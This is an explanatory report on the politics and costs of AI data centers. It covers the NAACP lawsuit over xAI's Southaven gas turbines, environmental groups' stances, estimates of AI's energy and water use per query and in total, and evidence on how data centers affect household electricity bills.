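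These figures are estimates of what the turbines could emit. Gizmodo reported that nobody was monitoring pollution from the 46 turbines then on the site, so there were no measurements to check the estimates against. The pollutants are harmful, but nobody knows how much the plant has harmed its neighbors. In a separate class action, Southaven residents say the turbines' nearly constant noise has disrupted their sleep and lowered the value of their homes.

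The Trump administration joined the NAACP case on xAI's side in June. It argued that the data center was vital to national security because the military uses a version of Grok. It also argued that the federal government could end a private lawsuit under the Clean Air Act. Judge Debra Brown let the government join but on October 19 rejected its attempt to dismiss the case. She wrote that Congress meant to let people sue when governments decline to enforce the law, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit* reports that she also considered the national security concerns irrelevant to the case.

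On October 30, Brown denied xAI's own motion to dismiss. She ruled that the turbines were not mobile sources, that the NAACP had the right to sue, and that the Constitution allows such suits. The ruling removed xAI's main defense, but she has not yet decided whether the company is liable. The law firm Arnold & Porter expects appeals that will affect other data center lawsuits, according to *Court Rejects Government’s Power To Dismiss Citizen Suits* (2026). On November 30, the federal government asked the court for permission to appeal, as Setty (2026) reports in *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*.

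The ruling has not made Mississippi require permits for the turbines. La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* reports that the state regulator, which is not a party to the case, said the order did not bind it. The regulator had already given some turbines five extra months because the permanent plant was late. It has been stricter about water, and the company faces fines for starting construction in Southaven without water permits.

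The company says it will remove all 69 temporary turbines by July 2027 as it switches to the permanent 1.2 GW plant, according to TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti* (2026). The NAACP has asked for a preliminary injunction, which would restrict the turbines while the case continues, but Brown had not ruled on it by early November.

xAI's data center would stay open even if the NAACP won everything it is asking for in its lawsuit. The NAACP wants the court to declare that xAI broke the law, order the best available pollution controls and impose fines of up to $124,400 for each day of violation. At that rate, one violation lasting a year would cost xAI about $45 million. That is small compared with the $20 billion xAI has announced for Southaven, though the court could find several violations.

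The injunction is the part of the case most likely to affect AI training. The first 27 turbines alone can supply enough electricity for about 400,000 average American homes, so xAI might have to run fewer chips if it lost the temporary turbines before the permanent plant was ready. Once that plant is running, winning this lawsuit would do little to slow training, though the separate appeal against the plant's permit still could.

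If Colossus 2 ran on new clean power, this lawsuit would have no basis. The NAACP might still object to the data center on other grounds, since it has backed the national coalition against unrestricted construction.

### Data centers with clean power

Climate Power's approach would make data centers easier to build. It commissioned a poll from the research firm Global Strategy Group, which advised that wind and solar power could win over people who would otherwise oppose a local project. In Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026), voters opposed a data center in their own community by nine points but supported one with clean energy by 31 points. If Climate Power succeeded, officials would approve data centers that bring new wind and solar farms, which would be a loss for safety advocates who want fewer data centers.

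Public Citizen, the advocacy group that checked Texas's permit freeze, combines this approach with the harder line. It wants policymakers to require renewable energy, and it also refers readers to AI Now's toolkit for ways to stop or restrict construction.

The NRDC has even supported a step toward reopening a nuclear plant. The 615 MW Duane Arnold plant in Iowa closed after a storm damaged its cooling towers in August 2020. Its owner, NextEra Energy, wants to restart it by early 2029 and sell more than 90% of its power to Google, according to Iowa Public Radio's *What restarting the Duane Arnold power plant tells us about nuclear energy* (2026). Google would get at least 550 MW for its data centers.

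In March 2026, the NRDC told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that it supported transferring the license of a closed nuclear plant in Palo, Iowa, to NextEra, an early step in restarting the plant. Axios' *AI power demand cracks resistance to nuclear power* (2026) reports that the NRDC said the restart would probably benefit the climate and consumers, and that coal and gas might otherwise supply Google's data center. But the NRDC did not endorse the restart as a whole and took no general position on nuclear power or data centers, as Kelley's *Environmental group backs ownership plan at former Palo nuke plant* (2026) reports. Nat Purser, a policy advocate at the technology policy group Public Knowledge, therefore overstated the NRDC's support when writing in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* that it had "just supported its first nuclear project ever, to power a data center."

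The regulator approved the transfer on March 30, though it might well have done so without the NRDC's help. Even this limited support angered opponents of nuclear power. The anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear pointed out in *NRDC lends its support to restart closed reactor* that Duane Arnold is nearly identical to the three reactors that melted down in Japan in 2011.

The NRDC's Kit Kennedy told Kelley that the group wants to make sure no data center runs on coal or gas. A training campus with new clean power would meet that demand, although the NRDC could still object to its location or water use. If a reopened reactor supplied the power, the NRDC might support the campus while AI Now and the anti-nuclear signers of the December letter opposed it.

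### What the groups say about AI itself

None of these organizations campaigns against data centers because advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. The December letter did criticize AI itself, for "lost jobs, social instability and economic concentration," and cited an AI executive's warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. It did not mention AI systems escaping human control or helping people build weapons. The NAACP's case is about air pollution, and the NRDC's comments are about energy. AI Now's toolkit uses the phrase "catastrophic risk" to describe the danger of weaker safety rules for nuclear plants.

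Food & Water Watch and AI Now refer approvingly to the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill. Supporting the bill commits them to at least one demand that many safety advocates share, federal review before release, even if neither group emphasizes it.

AI Now also wants AI regulated directly, so that any data centers that get built cannot serve "technology that harms people." The harms it describes mostly come from how companies use AI, for instance when employers or landlords use it to gain power over workers and tenants. Even strong state laws against these uses would not necessarily require safety tests for frontier models.

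A more promising shared demand is that the federal government not override state and local AI laws. AI Now wants Congress to prevent such overrides. The lawmakers behind the state frontier safety laws have the same interest, because a broad override could cancel their laws along with the protections AI Now wants for workers and tenants.

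## How much energy and water AI uses, per query and in total

The environmental groups that want a moratorium object to the electricity and water that data centers use. Defenders of AI often reply that a chatbot query uses almost none. Both sides can be right, because a small amount per query can add up to a large total.

AI's energy and water use can be measured per query, per user, per site or across the industry. A query is one request to an AI system and its answer. A user's total depends on how many requests that person makes and how demanding they are. A site is a data center campus with its own neighbors, power lines and water supply. The industry is every data center in the world, including the many that mostly store files and run websites. A query can use very little electricity even when the campus that processes it uses as much as a city.

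### A short chatbot answer

The energy an AI query uses is usually measured in watt-hours (Wh). One watt-hour is a thousandth of the kilowatt-hour on a household bill. Researchers and journalists long quoted 3 Wh for a ChatGPT query, ten times the figure for a Google search. Alex de Vries published that number in 2023, after converting the analyst firm SemiAnalysis's estimate of ChatGPT's computing costs into electricity use.

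Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* points out that SemiAnalysis assumed 4,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output per query. A token is a fragment of text, about three-quarters of a word on average, so 2,000 tokens are about 1,500 words. Few chatbot answers are that long. De Vries also assumed that the servers drew their maximum power.

In 2025, the research institute Epoch AI estimated how much energy GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading general-purpose model, used per query. Epoch assumed a 500-token answer.

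1. The model needs about 200 billion calculations per token, two for each of the roughly 100 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the model) that it uses at a time. A 500-token answer therefore takes 100 trillion calculations.
2. An Nvidia H100 GPU can perform 989 trillion calculations a second, so at full speed it would need about a tenth of a second. Epoch AI assumed that GPUs manage 10% of full speed in practice, which makes it one second.
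3. Each GPU, with its share of the server and the building, can draw 1,500 watts. Epoch AI assumed 70% of that on average, and 1,050 watts for one second is about 0.3 Wh.

The result depends heavily on guesses about the model's size and how busy the GPUs are. With other assumptions, Epoch AI's estimate ranges from about 0.1 to 4 Wh.

In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh. Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, welcomed the figure but noted that Altman did not explain what an average query is, how OpenAI calculated the figure, or whether it includes training.

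Google published much better evidence that August in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The company metered the machines that run its Gemini chatbot and divided the energy by the number of prompts. The median text prompt used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. AI chips used 0.14 Wh of that, ordinary processors and memory 0.06 Wh, machines on standby 0.02 Wh, and cooling and other building overhead 0.02 Wh. The figure leaves out training, outside networks and the user's phone or laptop.

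Google calculated this "median" in an unusual way. It ranked its models by average energy per prompt and reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt. A few very heavy prompts barely affect this figure, so it describes typical use well. For the same reason, multiplying 0.24 Wh by the number of prompts would not give Gemini's total consumption. That calculation requires the average across all prompts, which Google did not publish.

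Google also found that the median prompt used 33 times as much energy a year earlier, which would be about 8 Wh. De Vries's estimate of 3 Wh may have been more accurate for 2023 than it looks now.

Estimates of energy use per query agree fairly well for the chatbots of 2025. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) puts 134 published estimates on a common basis. The five for the standard version of a major chatbot, or something similar, all fall between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. One of the five is Altman's unexplained number and three are calculations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five measurements would be. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives 0.6 Wh for a free chatbot, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. Even at that rate, an average American household would have to send more than 400 messages a day to raise its electricity use by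 1%.

### Reasoning models, video and agents

Short text answers are among the least energy-intensive things people now ask AI to do. A reasoning model generates a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. An agent calls a model repeatedly to complete one task, and each call reprocesses a growing record of the work so far. Bahi's central estimates cover systems from 2023 to 2026.

| Task | Central estimate (Wh) | Range (Wh) |
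|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 |
| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 |
| Chat about a long document | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 1.1–34 |
| One short video | 124 | 4.3–944 |
| One task for a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 |
| A developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 | 1,200–5,900 |

The figures for the heavier tasks are much less reliable. Nine of the ten estimates behind the reasoning figure come from a single modeling study. The video figure is the middle of three estimates, all for openly available models, because no company has published measurements for its best video system. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) cites a similar figure from the IEA, 115 Wh for a six-second clip.

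The figure for an agent task comes from one person's records. Climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analyzed his own use of a coding agent in The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*. No provider discloses how much energy an agent spends rereading text it has already processed, so he had to guess, and that guess accounts for most of the range in his estimate. Fast Company Middle East misprinted his result as 150 kilowatt-hours, about five days of electricity for an American household, which is a thousand times too high.

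The IEA also thinks that video, reasoning and agent tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as simple text, although Bahi's figure for reasoning is only about 14 times as much. Someone who asks a chatbot 20 short questions a day uses about 7 Wh, while a developer who works with coding agents all day might use 7% of an average household's daily electricity.

### From one query to the whole industry

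Chatbot users were sending more than 2.5 billion queries a day by July 2025, according to *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data*. At 0.34 Wh each, those queries would use 850 megawatt-hours a day. That is an average of about 35 MW, less than 4% of what a one-gigawatt campus can draw. The first 27 gas turbines that xAI installed in Southaven could generate 14 times that average. If every query had needed a reasoning answer at 4.7 Wh, the average would still be only about 490 MW.

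AI as a whole uses far more than this. Ostrovsky estimates its power use at tens of gigawatts in mid-2026. The research firm Gartner, which Bahi cites, expects data centers to use 565 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2026, with AI servers using 31% of that, or about 20 GW on average. (A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours.) The 2.5 billion short answers would use less than 0.2% of the AI servers' share. Even if people now get three times as many, they would use about 0.5%.

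Developing new models uses some of the rest. Epoch AI estimates that training a model of GPT-4o's generation took 20 to 25 MW for about three months, and the power needed for a frontier training run has roughly doubled every year. In Ostrovsky's figures for three developers, including OpenAI, the final training run took less than a quarter of each company's computing budget for research and development. Most of the budget went on experiments, dead ends and models they never released.

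Running finished models probably takes more energy than developing them. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) attributes the vast majority of AI's energy use to inference, citing data from the largest cloud companies. If that is right, most inference must be heavier than short chatbot answers, such as agents, video, or software that calls a model dozens of times in the background per request. Bahi calculates that if a billion people each gave an agent ten tasks a day, the agents would use about 63 GW, nearly as much as Gartner expects all the world's data centers to use in 2026. He offers this as an illustration of scale, not a forecast.

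According to Gartner, AI servers use 31% of data center electricity, and ordinary computing, cooling and other equipment use the remaining 69%. People who quote the total for all data centers as AI's consumption therefore overstate it by a factor of two or three.

The IEA estimates that data centers used 415 TWh of electricity in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's total, and 485 TWh in 2025. It projects that they will use about 950 TWh in 2030, or 3%. Consumption is growing much faster at AI-focused data centers than at the rest. It rose by 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030.

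Forecasts in this field have a poor record. Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* repeats an estimate that data centers could approach 1,050 TWh by 2026, nearly twice what Gartner now expects. Current forecasts also conflict. Ostrovsky calculates that AI data centers in the US alone could need 100 GW by the end of the decade if recent growth continues. The IEA's 950 TWh equals an average of 108 GW for all the world's data centers, AI or not. The IEA instead expects shortages of chips and grid equipment to limit construction.

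At full power, a one-gigawatt campus uses as much electricity as about 830,000 homes. That can matter a great deal to the surrounding region, but it is less than 2% of what all data centers used in 2025.

### What water estimates include

Water estimates vary even more than energy estimates because researchers don't all count the same water. Many data centers evaporate water on site to cool their chips, and the power plants that supply them, often far away, use water too. Estimates can measure withdrawal, which is all the water a plant or data center takes from a river, aquifer or pipe, or consumption, which is the part that does not go back, usually because it evaporates. Power plants return most of the water they withdraw.

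The claim that a conversation with ChatGPT uses a bottle of water goes back to a 2023 study by Pengfei Li, Shaolei Ren and colleagues at the University of California, Riverside. They estimated that GPT-3, running in Microsoft's American data centers, consumed 500 milliliters of water for every 10 to 50 medium-length answers, or 10 to 50 milliliters each, including water consumed at power plants. WIRED (2025) mentions a popular claim that writing one email with AI uses a whole bottle, which is 10 to 50 times the study's estimate for one answer.

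Altman said that ChatGPT uses about 0.3 milliliters of water per query, but he did not explain what that includes. Google's figure is 0.26 milliliters, or five drops, for the median prompt. Elsworth and colleagues calculated it by multiplying the prompt's energy use, excluding building overhead, by the 1.15 liters of water that Google's data centers consume per kilowatt-hour. Google's figure covers only the water that evaporates on site.

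Ren objected that Google had left out power plants, which use much more of the water. PC Gamer's *They're just hiding the critical information* takes its title from his comments. Google called its result orders of magnitude lower than the Riverside estimate, but that estimate includes water for power generation as well as cooling, while Google counted only cooling water.

Leaving out the water used by power plants does not explain most of the gap between Google's figure and the GPT-3 estimate. Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading*, interprets the Riverside study as estimating that, on average in the US, about 15% of AI's water consumption occurs inside the data center. If the same were true of Google, including power plants' water would raise its figure from 0.26 to about 1.7 milliliters, a third of a teaspoon, which is well below the 10 to 50 milliliters estimated for GPT-3.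 Newer chips and more efficient models probably account for much of the remaining difference.

Experts also disagree about whether to count the water used by power plants. Jonathan Koomey, a computing researcher who co-wrote a national study of data centers, told WIRED that it should be excluded because people rarely count it for other industries. Masley adds that much of this water evaporates from reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams, and that the estimates ignore the rain those reservoirs collect.

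De Vries, who now uses the name de Vries-Gao, criticized Google's carbon figure, according to Analytics Insight's *Google's New Study Claims Gemini AI is Eco-Friendly*. Google reported "market-based" emissions, which give a company credit for the clean power it buys. By that method, its electricity caused 94 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour in 2024, while the grids its data centers draw from emitted 345 grams. With the higher number, the median prompt would cause about 0.09 grams of emissions instead of 0.03. That difference is tiny for one user but large for the company as a whole.

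Masley responds to this criticism in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI* that such coverage encourages people to believe their prompts add significantly to their personal water use. The numbers support his view that they don't, even counting the water used by power plants.

### The corrected figure in *Empire of AI*

The best-known mistake about AI and water appeared in *Empire of AI*, a popular book by the journalist Karen Hao. The book claimed that a data center Google proposed for Cerrillos, a Santiago district where residents fought the project, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the district's roughly 88,000 residents.

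Masley divided the residents' supposed water consumption by the population and got 0.2 liters per person per day. Adults need to drink at least ten times that much to stay alive. He suspected that Hao had confused liters with cubic meters, which are 1,000 liters each.

He was right about the units. Hao (2025) and her Chilean collaborator traced the error to a government document that gave its figures in cubic meters but labeled them liters. According to Google's filing, the data center could use 169 liters a second, or 5.33 billion liters a year. The residents had used 5.10 billion liters in 2019, so the ratio was 1.045, not 1,045. Hao took responsibility for not checking the document and corrected the sentence to say that the data center "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos."

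She and Masley still disagree about the 169 liters a second, the most Google would have been allowed to draw. Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, are allowed about the same maximum and used only about 20% of it in a year. If Cerrillos had been similar, the data center would have used roughly a fifth as much water as the residents, or 2% to 3% of what the wider water system supplies to about 650,000 people.

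Hao kept the maximum because scientists have not agreed on how much to discount it and companies can ask for more water later. Amazon, for example, asked the government of Aragon, in Spain, to raise the limit at three existing data centers by 48%, citing climate change. Masley's number is the better guess for an ordinary year, although it relies on a comparison with one place in Oregon. During a drought, a water authority has to plan for the maximum that Hao used.

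Hao also corrected a global figure. She had written, citing the Riverside researchers, that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. That was their projection for withdrawal, and they projected consumption at 100 to 158 billion gallons, about a tenth as much. Masley calculated that data centers themselves would consume drinking water equal to about 3% of the book's original figure. Hao changed "consume" to "use" and explained that the total includes water for generating electricity. Masley praised both corrections.

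### Where water is scarce

Even the corrected Cerrillos figure is a very large amount of water, and Chile has been in drought for nearly 15 years. Companies have built or planned more than a dozen other data centers around Santiago.

The Google data center that used the most water in 2024, in Iowa, consumed about 2.7 million gallons a day, WIRED reports. That would supply about 64,000 people at the rate residents of Cerrillos use water. Most of Google's data centers used much less. The whole company used 10.9 billion gallons in 2025, or about 30 million a day. Willison (2026) calculates that this is about as much as 40 golf courses use in California's Coachella Valley.

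Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell University, told WIRED that data centers' water use is not a national crisis in the near term but will be a big problem in places where water is already short. Koomey agreed that each project has to be judged on its own design. Climate and the source of the water both matter, since some companies use treated wastewater instead of drinking water.

The type of cooling perhaps makes the biggest difference to how much water a data center uses. A developer can avoid most evaporation by using electric cooling, but the site then needs more power. Residents who win a promise of low water use may therefore get a data center that puts more strain on the grid. Google plans to use air cooling during normal operation at new data centers in places with high water stress.

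There is less evidence that data centers have harmed water supplies than that they could. Masley argues that they do not seem to have harmed access to water anywhere in the US. But companies and local governments often keep water use secret, which weakens this evidence. In 2022 a city in Oregon spent months in a legal fight with a newspaper to avoid revealing how much water Google used there, claiming that the number was a trade secret.

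### Which popular claims are true

A short chatbot answer does not use a bottle of water, and avoiding chatbots does almost nothing to help the climate. According to the IEA, if simple AI text answers replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centers use now. A widely read headline about taps running dry near a data center was also misleading. Masley, who thinks AI safety advocates should not repeat bad statistics, points out that the article was about the building's construction, not its cooling.

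Some defenders of AI make the opposite mistake of treating the small figure for a single query as proof that the industry's demand is small. Data centers' electricity use is growing quickly, and agents and video need far more energy than chat. But data centers' contribution to climate change is still modest. Ostrovsky notes that data centers of all kinds cause less than 1% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. The IEA expects their emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes by 2035, roughly 2% of the electricity sector's projected emissions.

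Whether a data center causes water shortages or dirty air depends on the site. The AI Infrastructure Coalition, an industry group, has written that data centers use less water than America's golf courses. That is plausible nationally. The country has 16,000 courses, and even at 100,000 gallons a day each, they would use more than 50 times as much water as Google. But a national comparison can't show whether a town with a shrinking aquifer has enough water for a data center.

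University of Tennessee researchers found that nitrogen dioxide levels spiked in Memphis neighborhoods near Colossus 1 after xAI installed its gas turbines. A data center that runs on grid power and is far from any homes would not expose residents to that pollution.

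## Whether data centers raise electricity bills

Data centers have already raised household electricity prices in some parts of the US, mostly since 2025. In other parts they have had little measurable effect, and they may have lowered prices where a utility had spare power.

A cost shift occurs when a utility's other ratepayers, the households and businesses that pay its regulated prices, cover part of the cost of serving data centers. Bills can also rise without a cost shift, for example when natural gas costs more, the utility replaces old wires, or a hot summer keeps air conditioners running.

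### How a new customer changes everyone's price

Suppose a utility sells 1 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Its power plants and lines cost $100 million a year no matter how much electricity people use, and fuel costs 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. To cover its costs, the utility charges 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, 10 for the plants and lines and 5 for fuel. A household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year pays $1,500.

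In this hypothetical example, a data center opens and buys another 1 billion kilowatt-hours at the same price as everyone else. The effect on bills depends heavily on what the utility has to build.

| Case | Fixed costs per year | Electricity sold (kWh) | Price per kWh | Household's yearly bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $100 million | 1 billion | 15¢ | $1,500 |
| Utility has spare capacity | $120 million | 2 billion | 11¢ | $1,100 |
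| Utility needs a new power plant | $260 million | 2 billion | 18¢ | $1,800 |
| Utility builds the plant, data center never opens | $260 million | 1 billion | 31¢ | $3,100 |
| No data center, but fuel rises to 8¢ | $100 million | 1 billion | 18¢ | $1,800 |

If the utility has spare capacity, it only has to add a substation. The data center raises the utility's costs by $70 million, including fuel, and pays $110 million. The extra $40 million goes toward fixed costs that the other customers used to cover alone.

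If the utility needs a new plant, serving the data center costs $210 million a year, but at 18 cents per kilowatt-hour the data center pays only $180 million. The other customers pay the remaining $30 million, which is the cost shift. If the company abandons the project after the utility has built the plant, the other customers pay for the whole plant.

Households also pay 18 cents if there is no data center and fuel gets more expensive. Their bills are the same as in the cost shift, so a rise in bills alone is not proof that a data center caused it.

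Utilities tend to predict that data centers will lower other customers' bills. Aaron Mitchell of Georgia Power told state legislators that adding 3,300 MW of generation for data centers would do so, according to WWNO's *Power for data centers could come at ‘staggering’ cost to consumers* (2025). ConsumerAffairs' *How much are data centers affecting your electric bill?* reports that the Indiana utility NIPSCO expects its data center agreements to save households $7 to $9 a month eventually. Ari Peskoe and Eliza Martin of Harvard Law School expect data centers to raise other customers' bills. Utilities have traditionally divided the cost of new plants and lines among all customers because everyone benefits from them, but Peskoe and Martin argue that this no longer makes sense when a few very rich companies need most of the new equipment.

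### Capacity auctions in the mid-Atlantic

A data center can also raise other people's electricity prices even if it pays the full price for its own. The clearest evidence comes from PJM Interconnection, which operates the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C.

PJM holds capacity auctions to make sure there will be enough power plants on the hottest and coldest days. It forecasts peak demand, normally three years ahead, and plant owners state how much capacity they will have ready and at what price. PJM accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough and pays them all the same price, roughly that of the most expensive offer it needed. Utilities then pass the cost on to customers.

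Suppose customers need 100 MW, and plant owners offer exactly that much for $50 per megawatt per day, or $5,000 a day in total. A data center adds 10 MW of demand, and the owner of the next plant charges $200 per megawatt, which becomes the price for all 110 MW. The data center pays $2,000 a day, the full price of its share, but the other customers' daily cost rises from $5,000 to $20,000. Most of the extra money goes to the owners of plants that already existed.

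Something like this happened in PJM after 2024. The independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimated how much data centers contributed by recalculating the auctions without data center load in the demand forecast.

| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Total cost | Part the monitor attributes to data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | no estimate |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion (63%) |
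| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion (45%) |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion (40%) |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion (38%) |

The prices come from *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?* in The Energy News Beat, and the monitor's estimates come from RTO Insider and Utility Dive. The dollar figures for 2026/27 equal the monitor's four-year totals, $29.4 billion out of $63.6 billion, minus the amounts for the other years.

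The data centers' share appears to shrink because PJM has capped the price since the 2026/27 auction. PJM calculated that the latest auction would have cost $29.7 billion without the cap. Even at the capped price, PJM bought 6,831 MW less than it needs for reliability.

PJM's customers are also paying for data centers that don't exist yet. About $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion for 2027/28 was for data centers that developers might finish by then, according to an earlier Utility Dive report. Some may never open. A local campaign that stops one of these projects after the auction does not change the price the project helped set.

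The monitor's figures need some caution. PJM (2026) points out that $16.4 billion is more than customers will pay at auction prices, because some utilities own plants or have contracts that protect them. Phillips notes in *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere* that the monitor also wants PJM to hold a separate auction for data centers. And recalculating an auction can't show how many old plants would have closed if nobody had expected the boom. But even an industry-funded review by the consulting firm E3 attributes about half of the recent increase in PJM's capacity prices to data centers, although the Data Center Coalition announced it under the headline *New Report Finds No Evidence Data Centers are Driving Higher Residential Electricity* (2026).

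In June 2025, New Jersey's utility board called capacity prices the main driver of increases of about $23 to $28 a month in household bills. That was the first summer customers paid the 2025/26 auction prices. Still, capacity is only one part of wholesale costs. Howland (2026), in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*, reports that total wholesale costs rose 46% to $56.7 billion in the first part of 2026, and that data center load made up 9% of the total.

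### Transmission lines and wholesale prices

Ratepayers also share the cost of new transmission lines, usually based on how much electricity each group of customers used in the past. A data center that hasn't opened has used none, so existing customers pay for lines built to serve it.

Researchers led by Fengqi You at Cornell University studied four large American grids and about 4,000 existing and proposed data centers to try to determine whether data centers raise electricity bills. Nature Energy published the study in November 2026. According to Kantra, in *AI data centers leave households paying billions in grid costs*, data centers caused $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs in 2025 and paid $3.12 billion of that, or 38%, while other customers paid the remaining $5.13 billion.

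CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* adds that households caused just under $3.5 billion of the spending but were billed more than $16 billion. They therefore overpaid by more than $12.5 billion, over twice what data centers underpaid. If these figures are right, other customers must have underpaid too, and making data centers pay in full would eliminate less than half of the households' overpayment.

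Households in New Jersey and Pennsylvania help pay for grid upgrades that data centers in Virginia need. Maryland's consumer advocate has complained to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) that PJM's rules assign the state $2 billion in capital costs for lines needed for data centers elsewhere. The advocate expects this to add about $1.6 billion to customers' bills over ten years.

Future data centers may raise household bills more through wholesale prices than through transmission charges. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) modeled what would happen in Texas if developers built all 371 data centers they had announced, totaling 38.9 GW, by 2030. Texas has no capacity auction, but its wholesale price can rise steeply when supply is short. In the main case, household electricity cost 1.64 cents more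 per kilowatt-hour in the summer season, or $16.40 on 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices caused 68% of the increase and transmission charges 32%. With weather from other years, the increase ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents.

This scenario assumes that all the announced data centers open, and many never do. But fewer data centers would not reduce the increase in proportion. With a quarter of the announced load, the wholesale part of the increase was still 0.67 cents, about 60% of what it was with the full load. Opponents who blocked most of the projects in Texas would save much less on their bills than they might expect.

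The modelers found that letting developers build gas plants next to the data centers protected households better, reducing the increase to 0.92 cents. This complicates efforts to unite people worried about bills with people worried about pollution, because the NAACP is fighting gas turbines beside a data center in Southaven.

### Studies that find little or no effect

Other studies seem to contradict this. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle compared states from 2019 to 2024 and found that average electricity prices, adjusted for inflation, fell in the states where demand grew most. Prices generally rose where demand shrank, according to the American Public Power Association. The link also appeared in regressions that try to separate the effect of growing demand from other causes.

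Spare capacity probably explains the result, as in the earlier example. American electricity demand had hardly grown for years, so many utilities could sell more without building much. But there are reasons not to apply the result to households today. The data end before PJM's customers began to pay the higher capacity prices. Companies may also choose to build data centers in states where power is cheap and likely to stay cheap. And the finding is about average prices for all customers, which can fall in a state even as its households pay a growing share of the costs. Utility Dive reported that over those five years, before adjusting for inflation, household prices rose 27% and commercial and industrial prices rose 19%.

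Vishrut Rana, Christian Kaps and Serguei Netessine, of Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, studied utilities instead of states. They linked 385 data centers to the 42 utilities that serve them and estimated what prices would have been without the data center capacity added from 2020 to 2025. Market Business News' *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* reports that data centers raised household prices by 0.17 cents per kilowatt-hour, about 4% of the total increase over that period. That is about $18 a year for an average American household. The effect on industrial customers was three times as large.

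The paper found no clear increase from data centers that belong to the major technology companies. The increases came from colocation centers, which rent space to other businesses. Households paid less where the utility already had experience with large industrial customers. The paper is preliminary and may miss part of the effect. A rise in PJM's capacity price affects customers across the region, including those whose utility serves no data centers. If the comparison included some of those utilities, the increase would have appeared on both sides and canceled out.

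Two reviews of earlier research conclude that data centers are not the main reason for higher bills. E3's review notes that prices have risen modestly in Texas and Virginia despite rapid growth, and more in California and New York, where demand has fallen. Columbia University's review, supported by Google's philanthropic arm, attributes higher bills to aging equipment, storms, fuel prices and regulation, according to T&D World's *Columbia Study*. About 70% of American transformers and transmission lines are at least 25 years old, so utilities would be spending heavily on them anyway. Both reviews have a financial link to the industry, but the costs they list are real.

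Most of these findings are compatible. Before 2025, new demand often used spare capacity and had little effect on prices nationally. Since then, PJM has run short of power plants and its prices have jumped. The effect also varies by region. Cornell estimates that data centers raised wholesale prices by almost 20% in California's southern Bay Area and about 17% around Dallas and Fort Worth, with no significant change in New York. The studies also measure different things, and a 20% rise in wholesale prices adds much less than 20% to a household's bill, which also covers local wires and other costs.

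Data centers' projected effect on electricity bills is more worrying than their effect so far. ConsumerAffairs cites a projection that data centers and cryptocurrency mining will raise the average American bill by about 8% by 2030, and by more than 25% in central and northern Virginia.

### Georgia's utility commission

Georgia voters elect the five members of the Public Service Commission, which regulates the rates and profits of Georgia Power. In November 2025 two Democrats, Peter Hubbard and Alicia Johnson, defeated Republican incumbents with nearly 63% of the vote each. Democrats had not won a statewide election for a state-level office there since 2006, according to Castanet's *Democrats win big over GOP incumbents*.

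The commission had approved six rate increases in three years, which added $43 a month to the average household's bill. The main causes were natural gas prices and cost overruns at a nuclear plant, not data centers, according to The Insider's *Демократы впервые за десятилетия будут контролировать энергорегулятор Джорджии*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. But people were already angry about their bills when they learned that Georgia Power planned a large expansion, much of it for data centers.

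Republicans called the result a fluke. Turnout was only 30% of that in the previous presidential election, and city elections in Atlanta had brought Democrats to the polls. Environmental groups had also spent more than $3 million on the two winners.

Democrats won again in November 2026, when turnout explains less of the result. Hubbard kept his seat, and Shelia Edwards beat a Republican whom pro-industry groups had backed with more than $3 million. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Democrats take PSC majority, setting up power bill fights* (2026) reports that Democrats now have a majority on the commission. Democrats also did well in Georgia's other major races, so it is hard to tell how many votes came from anger about electricity bills.

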